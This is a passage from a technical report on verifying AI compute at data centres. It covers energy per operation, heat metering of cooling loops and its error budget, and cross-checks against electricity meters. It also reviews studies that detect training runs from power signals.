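Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy per operation on an A100, the H100's predecessor. They had the chip multiply large matrices in 60 combinations of number format, data values and data location, then divided the energy reading from the chip's own counter by the number of operations. The results ranged from 0.79 picojoules for 8-bit integers to 19.5 for 32-bit numbers, a 25-fold difference. Number format had the largest effect, a factor of 13.5. Data values had an effect of almost a factor of two, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors than multiplying varied numbers. Data location had little effect, though it would matter far more in memory-bound work.

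Newer chips need less energy for the same operation. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) tested short bursts of matrix arithmetic on the A100 and on the H800, a close relative of the H100. In one common 16-bit mode, the A100 achieved 1.61 teraFLOPS per watt (0.62 picojoules per FLOP) and the H800 achieved 2.49 (0.40 picojoules per FLOP). The H800 used 0.17 picojoules per 8-bit operation. Efficiency also depended on the type of instruction, and the newer type, which programmers need to reach the H800's full speed, was on average about two-thirds as efficient as the older one.

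For 16-bit work on this generation of chips, the energy per operation is about 0.4 picojoules in a short test of the chip alone, 3.2 in the worked example, and 17 to 22 for a whole server fine-tuning a language model.

All of these figures are far above the physical minimum. The 3.2 picojoules in the worked example is about a billion times Landauer's limit for erasing one bit at room temperature. The comparison is loose because the limit applies to erasing bits, while a FLOP is a calculation on numbers of many bits. If each FLOP erased a thousand bits, the energy used would still be about a million times the minimum.

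If a verifier used Landauer's limit as the conversion rate, it would conclude that 10 megawatts over 30 days is enough for 9 × 10³³ bit erasures. That figure is correct but useless, because the conversion rate needs to reflect the efficiency engineers have reached so far. When it estimates future clusters, Epoch AI assumes that computing per watt will keep improving by a factor of 1.26 a year. At that pace, the energy per operation halves every three years and would take about 90 years to fall by a factor of a billion. Landauer's limit therefore won't determine the conversion rate any time soon, and verifiers will need to update their figures regularly.

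### Energy, chip-hours or FLOP

A verifier could use heat to estimate the energy a site used, the number of hours its chips worked, or the FLOP they performed. Heat tracks energy best. In the worked example, the verifier needs only the heat, the PUE and the time to calculate that the computers used 7,200 megawatt-hours. The EU's AI Act accepts energy as an indicator of training compute, so this figure alone might be of some use to a regulator.

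A verifier can also estimate chip-hours, though with less certainty, if it knows the chip model and has reason to think the servers are busy. The training runs that Newkirk and colleagues studied averaged between 4.6 and 7.79 kilowatts per server. At those rates, 7,200 megawatt-hours corresponds to between 7.4 and 12.5 million chip-hours. The high estimate is less than twice the low one, although the runs included very different models and one run was memory-bound. Chips that are switched off give off no heat, so this method can't show how many more an operator has in storage.

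The FLOP estimate is the least certain, and often the verifier can obtain only an upper bound. Every operation uses some energy, so the amount of heat limits how many operations the chips can have performed. If an H100 needs at least about 0.40 picojoules per operation in 16-bit arithmetic, then 10 megawatts over 30 days can't have produced more than about 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eight times the estimate in the worked example. A verifier who can't rule out 8-bit work has to set the bound higher. Heat doesn't provide a similar lower bound, because idle servers give off heat too. The upper bound can still show that a small site didn't train a very large model, but it can't show that a large site did.

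When the operator has declared a workload and cooperates in checking it, the verifier can improve the estimate. It could run part of the declared work on an identical server and measure the energy per operation, instead of taking that figure from a data sheet. When Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s of the same model, the results agreed to within 2 or 3%. The test server would have to run at the same clock speed and voltage as the operator's, and nobody yet has a practical way to confirm that from outside. The calibration would also apply only to the declared work. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that power measurements alone are a weak constraint on work that an operator is trying to hide, and the same must hold for heat.

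## Measuring a facility's heat at its cooling system

A verifier can measure the heat from a declared site fairly well, though heat may be poor evidence of what the chips were calculating. The cooling system collects most of the heat into a few pipes, and instruments on those pipes can measure how many megawatts they carry, often to within a few percent.

### Energy in and energy out

Calorimetry starts with a boundary, an imaginary surface around the equipment whose heat the verifier wants to know. Suppose it encloses a whole building. Electricity enters from the grid, and perhaps from solar panels or a power plant next door. Fuel for backup generators arrives by truck or pipe, and sunlight warms the roof. Heat leaves in the coolant, in exhaust air, in water vapor from cooling towers, through the walls and sometimes in a pipe to a heating network. Some sites buy chilled water from a supplier,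 which carries their heat away when it returns. Batteries, water tanks and the building's own concrete store energy for a while. The heat balance is:

*P* + *F* = *Q* + *L* + d*E*/d*t*

Here *P* is the electricity entering, *F* is all other energy entering per second, *Q* is the heat the verifier measures in the coolant, *L* is the energy leaving by every other route, and d*E*/d*t* is the rate at which the energy stored inside grows. To check *P* by measuring *Q*, the verifier must know the other terms or show that they are small.

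Some of the heat flows that bypass the cooling system are small, such as the loss through the walls and roof. A building with 10,000 square meters of wall and roof, where each square meter passes 0.3 watts per degree of difference between inside and outside, loses 60 kilowatts when the air outside is 20 degrees colder. That is 0.6% of the heat from a 10-megawatt site. In hot weather, heat flows into the building instead.

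### The calorimetry equation

The heat that a coolant carries away is:

*Q* = *ṁ* · *c*ₚ · Δ*T*

*Q* is the heat flow in watts, and *ṁ* is the mass of coolant passing the meter each second, in kilograms. The specific heat capacity *c*ₚ is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of the coolant by one kelvin (the same size as a degree Celsius), about 4,186 joules for water. Δ*T* is how much warmer the coolant is when it leaves than when it enters.

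If a site gives off 10 megawatts of heat and its cooling water warms by 10 K, the site needs 10,000,000 / (4,186 × 10), or about 239 kilograms of water per second. It could remove the same heat with twice as much water and a rise of 5 K, so the verifier has to measure both flow and temperature. The control system modeled in *Real-Time Control of Sustainable Data Centers* keeps the inlet and outlet temperatures steady and changes the flow as the computers' load changes, so thermometers alone would show almost no sign of those load changes at a site run this way.

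Suppose Δ*T* is wrong by 0.1 K, which is 1% of the 10 K rise, and the flow is also wrong by 1%. If the errors are independent, they combine to √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4%. That is 140 kilowatts, roughly the rated power of 110 H100s including their share of the rest of the server. With a rise of 5 K, the same 0.1 K would be a 2% error and the combined error would be 2.2%, so a verifier gets a more accurate reading when the operator runs the water slowly enough to warm more.

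A 100-megawatt site with a 10 K rise in water temperature needs 2,390 kilograms of water per second. The same 1.4% error is 1.4 megawatts at this size, or about 1,100 H100s. Such a site would probably have several cooling loops. With ten loops of 10 megawatts each and independent meter errors, some meters would read high and others low, and the error in the total would be only about 450 kilowatts. If every meter reads 1.4% low, though, the total is still 1.4 megawatts too low.

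Measuring for longer doesn't remove a systematic error either. Averaging 100 independent readings cuts random error, such as flicker in a flow reading, to a tenth of that in a single reading. But if a sensor pair understates the temperature rise by 0.1 K today, it will probably do so all month, and the average will be too low by the same amount. Over 30 days, a constant error of 140 kilowatts adds up to about 100 megawatt-hours.

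Meters can share a systematic error if a laboratory calibrated them all against the same faulty reference, or if someone entered the wrong coolant in their settings. Operators often mix propylene glycol into the water that runs through servers, and the mixture carries a few percent less heat per liter than pure water. A meter set up for water would overstate the heat on every loop that uses the mixture, so the verifier should test a sample of the coolant.

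### Where to put the meter

The servers at a hypothetical site use 10 megawatts. Cold plates carry 8 megawatts of heat into a liquid loop, and the other 2 warm the air in the room. Room fans, lights and losses in power equipment add 0.3 megawatts indoors. A chilled-water system cools both the liquid loop and the room air, and its compressors use 1.5 megawatts. Transformers and tower fans outdoors use another 0.2 megawatts. The table omits the small amounts of heat that come from pumps or pass through walls.

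| Where the verifier measures | Reading | What the reading includes |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid loop at the racks | 8.0 MW | Heat from the cold plates only |
| Chilled-water loop | 10.3 MW | All the servers' heat, plus fans, lights and electrical losses indoors |
| Condenser loop to the cooling towers | 11.8 MW | The same, plus the compressors' work |
| Electricity meter for the whole site | 12.0 MW | Everything, including equipment outdoors |

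Measuring at the racks excludes the building's overheads, but it also misses the heat from air-cooled parts. The same equation works for air, but carrying 2 megawatts with a 10 K rise takes about 200 kilograms (165 cubic meters) of air per second, which leaves through many openings at uneven speeds. If the verifier knows the heat carried by the air only to within 10%, the error is 200 kilowatts, compared with about 113 kilowatts for the liquid. A better flow meter on the liquid loop would therefore hardly reduce the total error.

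Pipes also lose heat before the water reaches the meter. *iDataCool* (2013) describes a water-cooled research cluster of three racks, in which the water warmed by about 5°C. At a constant flow, the rise became somewhat smaller as the outlet water got hotter, because the imperfectly insulated system lost some heat to the surroundings. At AI sites that use warm water, a rack meter could likewise understate the servers' heat unless the operator insulated the pipes well.

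Chips also give off more heat for the same work when their cooling water is warmer. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) uses measurements from a liquid-cooled server that ran a training workload with coolant entering at 24, 39 and 47°C. Power rose by about 0.28% for each degree. At that rate, raising the inlet temperature from 20 to 45°C would increase the servers' heat by about 7% with no extra computing. This would distort a conversion from heat to FLOP, but it wouldn't affect a comparison of heat with electricity, since both rise together. A verifier with a heat meter can correct for the distortion because the meter already records the inlet temperature.

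The chilled-water loop is probably the best place for a single measurement at a site like the one in the table, because it collects heat from both the liquid and the air. It works less well at sites with economizers, which use cold outdoor conditions for cooling without running the chillers. Jagdale and Aljbour distinguish air-side from water-side economizers. An air-side economizer brings in outdoor air and blows the warm air out, so that heat may never enter the chilled water, and the loop's reading would fall in winter even if the servers' workload stayed the same. A water-side economizer keeps the heat in the water but bypasses the chillers, so the meter should be on the main pipe that serves the whole loop, not on an individual chiller.

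Further out, the verifier has to subtract the work of the chillers. A chiller takes in heat at its evaporator and releases it at its condenser. BCA's *Code on Periodic Energy Audit of Building Cooling Systems* (2023), from Singapore's building regulator, writes the balance as:

*q*(condenser) = *q*(evaporator) + *W*(input)

*W*(input) is the power that reaches the compressor, which may be less than the power its motor draws. In an open-drive chiller the motor is outside the refrigerant, so if it draws 100 kilowatts and is 90% efficient, only 90 kilowatts count in the heat balance and the other 10 warm the machine room. The code also includes a correction for pump heat. A pump that draws 30 kilowatts, with a motor efficiency of 90% and a pump efficiency of 80%, adds 5.4 kilowatts of heat to the water.

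These corrections are small if the verifier meters the cooling equipment, but guessing them is risky. BCA and IMDA's *BCA-IMDA Green Mark for New Data Centres* (2019), the Singapore government's certification criteria, limits the cooling system at a large water-cooled site to 0.75 kilowatts of electricity per refrigeration ton (3.52 kilowatts of heat) for the highest rating and 0.85 for the lowest. Removing 10 megawatts of heat would take 2.1 megawatts of electricity at the first limit and 2.4 at the second. The difference is about twice the error of the heat meter in the earlier example.

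Heat is even harder to measure after it leaves the cooling tower. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 megajoules, and that energy leaves in the vapor without warming the air. If evaporation removed all 11.8 megawatts in the table, the tower would lose nearly 5 kilograms of water a second, or about 420 tonnes a day. A verifier can avoid measuring vapor by metering the heat in the liquid water piped to the tower.

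Metering the tower's water supply gives a second check on the heat, and BCA and IMDA award points for doing it. The check is rough because towers also lose heat by warming the air and drain off some water to limit mineral build-up. It doesn't work at sites that evaporate no water. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) found that cooling with warm water eliminated on-site water use in a simulated data center in Tampa, Florida.

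Stored heat mostly affects short measurements. A tank holding 1,000 cubic meters of chilled water absorbs 9.3 megawatt-hours if it warms by 8 K, which is nearly an hour of heat from a 10-megawatt site. The water in the pipes can matter too. If a loop holding 100 cubic meters warms by 1 K over an hour, it absorbs heat at an average of 116 kilowatts, almost as much as the meter's error. Over 30 days the effect is small, since warming or cooling the tank by 8 K once would change the total by only 0.13%. A verifier can also record the tank's temperature and correct for it.

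Heat sold to a district heating network needs its own meter, which the site may already have because the buyer pays for the heat. This meter is useful evidence because the buyer gains nothing if it overstates the delivery. However, its reading may also include heat added by a heat pump. Meta's data center in Odense supplies water at over 60°C, according to Jagdale and Aljbour, and reaching that temperature may require one. If a heat pump delivers four units of heat for each unit of electricity it uses, only about 8.6 of the 11.4 megawatts that Odense delivers on average come from the data center. Demand for heating falls in summer, so the site still needs ordinary cooling equipment, which the verifier also has to meter.

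### Instruments and standards

The European Union's *Directive 2014/32/EU* (2014), which regulates measuring instruments, describes a heat meter as having a flow sensor, a pair of temperature sensors and a calculator. Most flow sensors measure volume, so the calculator has to convert liters to kilograms. Water is about 0.8% less dense at 45°C than at 20°C, so the calculator must allow for whether the flow sensor is on the cold pipe or the warm one. The directive requires manufacturers to mark on the meter which pipe the flow sensor belongs on.

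An electromagnetic flow meter puts a magnetic field across the pipe. Water conducts electricity slightly, and as it moves through the field it produces a voltage proportional to its speed. The meter has no moving parts, but it replaces a section of pipe and doesn't work with coolants that don't conduct, such as the oils used to immerse some servers.

An ultrasonic flow meter sends pulses of sound through the liquid in both directions. The pulse traveling with the flow takes less time, and the difference in travel times gives the liquid's speed. If the water moves at 2 meters per second and the sound travels half a meter along the flow, the travel times differ by less than a microsecond, so measuring the speed to within 1% requires timing that difference to within about 9 billionths of a second. Some ultrasonic meters clamp onto the outside of a pipe, so a technician can install them without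 shutting down the cooling. These meters work best on a long straight stretch of pipe, because bends and valves make the water swirl.

The temperature sensors are usually thin platinum elements whose electrical resistance rises with temperature. Manufacturers sell them in matched pairs because Δ*T* is the difference between their readings. If both sensors read 0.2 K too high, Δ*T* is still correct, but if only one does, the measurement of a 10 K rise is off by 2%. A sensor strapped to the outside of a pipe measures the temperature of the metal, which may be cooler than the water inside. The European heat-meter standard EN 1434-1, in the edition from the Slovenian standards body SIST (2022), excludes surface-mounted temperature sensors, so a verifier who clamped all the sensors to the outside of the pipes couldn't claim to meet it.

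The European Union's directive sets three accuracy classes, of which class 1 is the strictest. A meter's permitted error, in percent, is the sum of the limits for its three parts. For class 1, the limits are 1 + 0.01*q*ₚ/*q* for the flow sensor, 0.5 + 3Δ*θ*ₘᵢₙ/Δ*θ* for the temperature pair and 0.5 + Δ*θ*ₘᵢₙ/Δ*θ* for the calculator. Here *q* is the flow, *q*ₚ the highest flow the meter can handle permanently, Δ*θ* the temperature difference and Δ*θ*ₘᵢₙ the smallest difference for which the manufacturer designed the meter. At full flow, with a 10 K difference and a meter designed for differences of 3 K or more, the total limit is about 3.2% for class 1 and 4.2% for class 2. A good meter should do better than its legal limit, but a verifier who relies only on a class 1 certificate has to allow for an error of 320 kilowatts at a 10-megawatt site, more than twice the 140 kilowatts calculated earlier.

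The directive covers heating circuits in residential, commercial and light industrial use, but not cooling circuits. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/706* (2026) extends the rules to cooling, and member states must apply it from October 2028. It also lets manufacturers design meters for temperature differences as small as 1 K, whereas the older directive allowed only minimums of 3, 5 or 10 K. This matters for data centers, where the operator may prefer a fast flow and a small temperature rise.

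Singapore already has stricter rules for data centers. To certify a new one, BCA and IMDA require permanent temperature sensors accurate to 0.05°C and, where possible, an electromagnetic flow meter with an uncertainty of 1%. With two such sensors, Δ*T* would be accurate to about 0.07 K if their errors were independent, and to 0.1 K in the worst case. These figures are close to those in the 10-megawatt example, so an error of 1.4% is realistic for the water loop, at least with new instruments in good condition. The instruments need maintenance to stay that accurate. The European Union's 2014 directive allows temperature sensors to drift by up to 0.1°C in a durability test, which alone is 1% of a 10 K rise.

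### Heat balances of real data centers

BCA and IMDA require operators to test these instruments with one kind of heat balance. The operator measures the chillers' evaporator heat, compressor power and condenser heat every minute for a week, and more than 80% of the results must balance to within 5%. Sites with water-cooled chillers certified under the 2019 criteria should therefore have a week of such data on file. SGBC's *BCA and IMDA launch Green Mark for Data Centre 2024 criteria* (2024) reports that the two agencies have since updated the criteria.

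The test is a good way to find a broken sensor, but it compares heat on the two sides of the chiller rather than heat with the servers' electricity, so it can miss an error that both sides share. Suppose both flow meters at the site in the table read 5% low. The chilled-water heat then appears to be 9.8 megawatts instead of 10.3, and the condenser heat 11.2 instead of 11.8. Adding the 1.5 megawatts of compressor power to the chilled-water heat gives 11.3 megawatts, which is within 1% of the condenser heat, so the site passes even though its chilled-water reading is half a megawatt too low.

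A verifier could catch this by also comparing the chilled-water heat with the electricity used indoors. The operator may already collect the necessary data. The Singapore government's *Requirements on Measurement & Verification (M&V) System* lists the minimum measurements for a chilled-water plant: the flow and the supply and return temperatures on both loops, and the power drawn by the chillers, pumps and cooling towers. BCA and IMDA separately require meters for the total energy used by the site and by its computing equipment. Together, the two sets of readings would give a heat balance for nearly the whole facility.

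Published examples of that comparison are hard to find. *iDataCool* measured the relevant quantities, with sensors for the water entering and leaving its three racks and for the electricity they drew, but it was a small research system built to study the reuse of heat. One search for measured heat balances of working data centers found none for a large AI site. Some may well exist, and operators presumably have many in their records.

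Researchers have tested models more thoroughly. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* compared its simulation with a separately developed one under 21 operating conditions, and the typical difference in loop temperature never exceeded 0.021 K. That is smaller than the error of the sensors Singapore requires. The agreement shows that the two simulations solve the same equations consistently, but it doesn't test the effects of leaky insulation and badly placed sensors in a real building. Estimates of calorimetry's accuracy at a large AI site therefore still come from calculations based on instrument errors, and the first careful trial might show that unmetered heat causes more error than the instruments do.

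### What a heat meter adds to an electricity meter

An electricity meter is usually better than a heat meter for measuring energy. Singapore's criteria call for power meters of accuracy class 1 or better, which means errors of around 1%, and the 2026 directive's best class for vehicle-charging meters has a basic error limit of 0.5%. Baker and colleagues think a few standard meters might be enough to measure the power of a whole data center. Heat metering requires at least a flow sensor and two temperature sensors on every loop, and is normally less accurate.

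A heat meter is still worth installing because it provides an independent check on the electricity meter. Baker and colleagues suggest something like this in a footnote to their discussion of power meters. They warn that inspectors may need to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and propose checking the power readings against the cooling equipment and the heat the site gives off. If the operator reports 10 megawatts and runs another 2 through a hidden cable, the coolant will carry about 12 megawatts of heat. To conceal this, the operator would have to falsify both readings by matching amounts for as long as the hidden servers ran.

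The check helps most at sites with their own generators, whose electricity never passes through the grid meter, or with batteries, which shift when the site draws power from the grid. If a battery charges at 2 megawatts while the servers use 10, the grid meter shows 12 megawatts, and when the battery discharges at the same rate, the meter shows 8. The heat in the servers' coolant corresponds to 10 megawatts in both cases. A generator's waste heat leaves mostly through its exhaust and radiator, so it doesn't distort the reading of a heat meter on the servers' coolant loop, although an energy balance for the whole site has to include the fuel's energy. Baker and colleagues would place electricity meters on the units that distribute power to the servers, which would also measure power from generators and batteries. This works only if inspectors find every cable, and the heat meter provides some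 protection if they miss one.

If 1.4% and 1% are the standard deviations of the heat and electricity readings, the difference between the readings has a standard deviation of about 1.7%. To avoid frequent false alarms, the verifier might investigate only discrepancies of more than twice that. The threshold at a 10-megawatt site would then be about 350 kilowatts, or 270 H100s at rated power. At 100 megawatts it would be 3.5 megawatts, or 2,700 H100s, if all the meters share the same errors. The method can therefore expose a large hidden cluster, but at the biggest sites a few thousand chips might go undetected, and Baker and colleagues are concerned with activities of about that size.

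Calibrating the heat meter on site could lower the threshold. Aggreko (2024), a company that rents out power and cooling equipment, describes using electric boilers in place of 1.5 megawatts of water-cooled servers to test a data center's chillers. A verifier could use the same equipment to test a heat meter. The boilers turn a known amount of electricity into heat in the water, so if the meter reads 2% low, the verifier can correct for it. This would remove much of the systematic error, whatever its source. The correction might not hold at full load, where the water flows much faster, so it would be best to test at several flow rates.

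The verifier also has to be able to trust the sensors. An operator could route some of the water around the flow meter, or warm the inlet sensor to make the temperature rise look smaller. Heat-meter standards address some kinds of cheating. EN 1434-1 has a section on protection against fraud, according to the contents list of an earlier edition from SIST (2019), and the tests of OIML, the international organization for measurement law, include exposing a meter to a magnet. But these standards were written for heating bills, and a state with its own engineers and a strong motive would be far more capable of cheating than a customer trying to pay less.

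The verifier would need cameras, tamper-evident seals and occasional visits. At sites built to Singapore's criteria, inspectors could insert their own thermometers, because the rules require test openings next to each permanent sensor. BCA's audit code uses the same approach for other buildings. Auditors compare the permanent sensors with a calibrated portable one and require agreement to within 0.07°C.

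The operator also needs protection, since a device on the pipes could contain a hidden transmitter. Baker and colleagues borrow two practices from nuclear inspections for their power meters, and both would suit heat meters. Inspectors would read the logs on site under the operator's supervision, rather than have the meters send data out of the building. The operator could also open a random sample of the devices to check for unauthorized functions.

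Heat also takes time to reach the meter. At 239 kilograms per second, a loop holding 100 cubic meters takes about seven minutes to circulate once, which smooths out sudden changes in computing before they reach the meter. Operators may welcome this, because it hides fast signals that an electricity meter might record. A verifier adding up energy over weeks loses little, provided the meter can keep up with changes in flow. The US specification from ASTM (2018) defines a fast-response heat meter for circuits where flow or temperature normally changes suddenly, and large training runs that start and stop might require one.

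The simplest way to defeat the cross-check is to give hidden servers their own power cable and their own cooling, so that neither meter registers them. Inspectors would then have to find the equipment. Removing two megawatts of heat with water that warms by 10 K takes about 48 kilograms of water per second. At 2 meters per second, that flow needs a supply pipe about 17 centimeters across and a return pipe of the same size.

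## What heat reveals about the kind of work being done

A heat meter on a cooling loop can show how much energy a site's computers used over an hour or a month, but very little about what they were doing. Training and inference differ most clearly in how their power use varies from second to second, and the coolant smooths out nearly all of that variation before it reaches the meter. Electrical instruments can record these variations, and two papers from late 2026 use them to detect training without relying on the operator's chips or software.

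### How a cooling loop smooths the signal

When thousands of chips train one model together, they work in step. In each iteration, they calculate intensively, then draw less power while they exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models a cycle that repeats about once a second, with power falling by about 30% during the exchange.

Heat from the chips has to warm metal and water before a meter on the pipes can register it. Suppose the equipment and coolant absorb *C* joules for each degree they warm, and the loop carries away *k* watts for each degree by which they exceed the temperature of the incoming coolant. If the computers draw *P* watts and the coolant carries out *Q* watts, the heat balance becomes:

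τ · d*Q*/d*t* + *Q* = *P*, where τ = *C*/*k*

Engineers call this a first-order filter and τ its time constant. When the servers' power jumps to a new level, the heat flow covers 63% of the change after one time constant and 95% after three. If the power swings up and down *f* times a second, the swing in the heat flow is smaller by a factor of:

1 / √(1 + (2π*f*τ)²)

With a time constant of 60 seconds and one swing per second, 2π*f*τ is 377, so the swing shrinks to about 1/377 of its size. At a 10-megawatt site, a 3-megawatt power swing would become an 8-kilowatt swing in heat flow. If the water normally warms by 10 K, its temperature would vary by only 0.008 K. A very sensitive thermometer might detect such a small change, but it would have to respond within a fraction of a second and distinguish the change from turbulence in the water.

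The table gives the share of a power swing that remains in three kinds of reading. The last column is for an electricity meter that averages over half a second.

| Time between swings | Heat, 60-second time constant | Heat, 7-minute time constant | Electricity meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.27% | 0.04% | 64% |
| 10 seconds | 2.7% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| 1 minute | 16% | 2.3% | 100% |
| 10 minutes | 85% | 22% | 100% |
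| 1 hour | 99.5% | 81% | 100% |
| 1 day | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 60-second time constant is an assumption, and real loops will differ. If the water mixed thoroughly, the time constant would be the mass of water divided by the flow. At 239 kilograms per second, 60 seconds would correspond to about 14 tonnes of water, and seven minutes to about 100 tonnes. Water traveling along a pipe doesn't mix thoroughly, so the loop partly delays the signal without smoothing it. Close to the racks, where there is less water and metal to warm, the time constant might be 5 seconds, and the once-per-second swing would shrink to only 1/31 of its original size. Each further loop smooths the signal again, so two 60-second loops in a row would reduce the swing to about 1/142,000.

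The filter spreads heat out in time but doesn't remove any of it, so the total for a month is almost unaffected.

Slow changes in power also show up in heat measurements, and some of them might help identify the workload. A large training run may draw nearly constant power for weeks, while a public service is probably busier when its users are awake, and a heat meter would register that daily cycle. But an operator may run other jobs during the quiet hours, and a service with users around the world may have no quiet hours, so a steady reading is weak evidence of training.

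Average power is also weak evidence of the kind of work being done. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, training averages about 90% of its peak power and inference about 50%. But they chose the inference figure themselves, and a busier service would use more power.

### What electrical measurements can detect

Kimpson and colleagues tested whether one power meter for a whole facility would be enough to detect training. They had no measurements from a real site with many chips, so they simulated them. One large job, either training or inference, used 90% of the computing power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs used the rest. The simulated meter took 20 readings a second for five minutes.

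The detector looks for the rhythm of the iterations. It cuts the record into overlapping 16-second frames and calculates how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. The rhythm may drift as hardware heats up or slows down, so the detector searches for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from one frame to the next. This method, called Viterbi tracking, was already used to follow sounds in sonar.

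The alarm threshold was set so that 1% of the records with inference as the large job would trigger it. With 200 simulated records of each kind, the detector caught every training run when the rhythm drifted by up to 0.4 cycles per second, and 96% at the largest drift tested, 1.5 cycles per second. A simpler test for one fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with no drift but only 23% at a drift of 0.4 cycles per second.

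The meter doesn't have to be especially fast. Two readings a second were enough for detection, provided each averaged over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% with one reading a second. Averaging over a full second reduced it to 32%, even at 20 readings a second, because averaging over a whole cycle cancels the swing.

A heat meter is much too slow for this. Frequency analysis measures the square of a swing's size, so when the coolant reduces a swing to 1/377 of its size, the measured strength falls to about 1/142,000. The background fluctuations of the simulated training load are about a thousand times as strong as the electricity meter's noise, so after this smoothing they would be far weaker than that noise. The training rhythm would probably be hard to pick out as well. This rough calculation makes detection at the main pipe look unlikely, but it can't rule out detection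 at a rack with very little water.

The simulation has limits even for electrical meters. The model of training draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the model of inference themselves and haven't checked it against real records. The detector also flags any load with a suitable rhythm, possibly a batch of inference requests or a chip's own power controls. When they simulated operators who tried to hide training, the most effective method escaped detection in 13% of day-long runs. In a small-scale test, that method needed 93% more computing to train a model equally well.

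In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used real hardware but only one chip, an Nvidia H200. A coil around one of its supply cables measured changes in current 199,808 times a second, for 23.4 hours in total. All the AI workloads used a small language model with 168 million parameters.

Kimpson's detector was trained only on permitted work, while most detectors are also trained on examples of forbidden work. Kimpson recorded the chip while it read prompts, generated text and sat idle, then fitted a statistical model to those recordings. The model flags any five-second stretch that differs too much from them. It flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training, including training that an operator might try to hide. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of the stretches of text generation and 0.1% of the idle stretches.

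For continuous monitoring, Kimpson raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive stretches looked wrong. This rule caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time. Less than half an hour was text generation. That work triggered no false alarms, but with so little data, its true rate could still be as high as about six an hour.

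The method depends on good recordings of the permitted work. When the recordings left out idle time, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle periods, which a verifier would soon have noticed. The problem was harder to notice when idle time was missing from the recordings that trained the model but present in those that set the alarm threshold, because the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and gave no false alarms. Kimpson therefore recommends testing a monitor with known training from time to time. Recordings also need to cover several days, since a model based on a few minutes from one day flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

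An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something the operator hadn't declared. Calculations unrelated to AI set it off almost continuously.

A heat meter measures the strength of the current but loses its pattern, which is the only part the monitor uses. The two could therefore work well together, with the current probe used to check the kind of work and the heat meter to check the amount.

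Fast readings aren't always necessary. Rahman and Tajdari, cited by Kimpson and colleagues, identified training with about 98% accuracy from readings taken once a second. But those readings came from counters inside the chips and covered memory use and other activity as well as power. A heat meter provides none of the extra information, and a verifier who doubts the operator may not trust counters on the operator's own chips.

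### Estimating the amount of work from energy

Two other experiments in 2026, by a single researcher, tried to estimate how many FLOP a training run performed. They relied mostly on the total energy the chips used, which is the quantity a heat meter measures best. The simplest version of the estimate is:

FLOP = (*E* − *P*ₒ*t*) / *e*

*E* is the energy used above the idle level, *P*ₒ is the extra power any job needs regardless of its size, *t* is the duration, and *e* is the energy per operation. The researcher found *P*ₒ and *e* from training programs with known FLOP counts, then tested the formula on others.

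The first experiment used a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for hobbyists and embedded devices. The researcher ran short imitations of language-model training in 26 configurations and kept the 21 in which the chip was active at least 80% of the time. The estimates also used a reading of memory activity, and their average error was 4.5%. The dataset was very small, and in 59% of the random test groups of seven programs, the error for at least one program was above 10%.

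The second experiment used two directly linked V100s, data center chips from 2017. The researcher ran each of 88 configurations ten times. A simple formula using power, memory activity and traffic between the chips had a median error of 15.1%, slightly worse than the 12.9% from power alone. A small neural network that used all three readings reduced the error to 10.4%. When the researcher chose workloads to mislead the estimator, the median error rose to about 25% in the most effective case, and the worst estimate was 41% too low.

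These errors are much smaller than the 38% calculated earlier for a verifier converting heat into FLOP, but the conditions were also much easier. The researcher knew the chip and the number format, used variations of one training program, and took the power readings from the chips' own sensors. A heat meter on a building's pipes would also measure heat from processors, fans and idle servers, and the verifier might know little about the software.

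None of these four experiments used temperature or coolant heat. The electrical results suggest that heat could give a rough estimate of the amount of work when the operator cooperates, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Whether totals are enough

Even an accurate total may not answer the questions a verifier cares about. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, makes this objection to measures such as a model's training FLOP or the split between training and inference. Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives examples of rules that rival states might agree on:

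- Developers must keep their models' written reasoning readable, so that supervisors can follow what the models are doing.
- They must report AI systems during and after training.
- They may deploy only systems on an approved list, even inside their own companies.
- Nobody may use AI for certain purposes, such as covert influence campaigns.

Cankaya is clearly right that totals are of little use for checking compliance with any of these rules. Even an approved model could be helping a student or writing propaganda, and the heat would be the same. Proof that a site was doing inference wouldn't show compliance either, because the rules concern which model it ran and for whom.

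Cankaya would instead collect evidence that can identify each piece of work. Devices on the network cables would compute digital fingerprints of all the traffic and send only those to the verifier, while the data stayed with the operator. The verifier could later pick fingerprints at random, and secured computers inside the facility would repeat the corresponding work and check it against the rules. The proposal is a working draft, and Cankaya asks readers whether it attempts too much.

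The objection is weaker for rules about totals. If an agreement requires developers to report runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, the verifier needs to know the total. Totals are also useful under detailed rules, because a server not connected to the monitored cables would leave no fingerprints. Cankaya seems to recognize this problem, since the proposal includes "resource accounting" among its additional defenses.

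Baker and colleagues propose a completeness check that uses this kind of accounting. The declared work has to explain all the chip-hours a site used. The total only has to show whether something is missing from the declaration, not what the chips were doing.

Suppose a site has 1,000 servers with eight H100s each. The operator declares that during one month 600 were training, 300 were doing inference and 100 were idle. The verifier runs samples of the declared work and finds that a server draws 7.3 kilowatts in training, 6 in inference and 1.8 when idle. The servers should therefore give off 6,360 kilowatts of heat on average. If the 100 servers declared idle were really training, the heat would be 6,910 kilowatts, which is 8.6% more.

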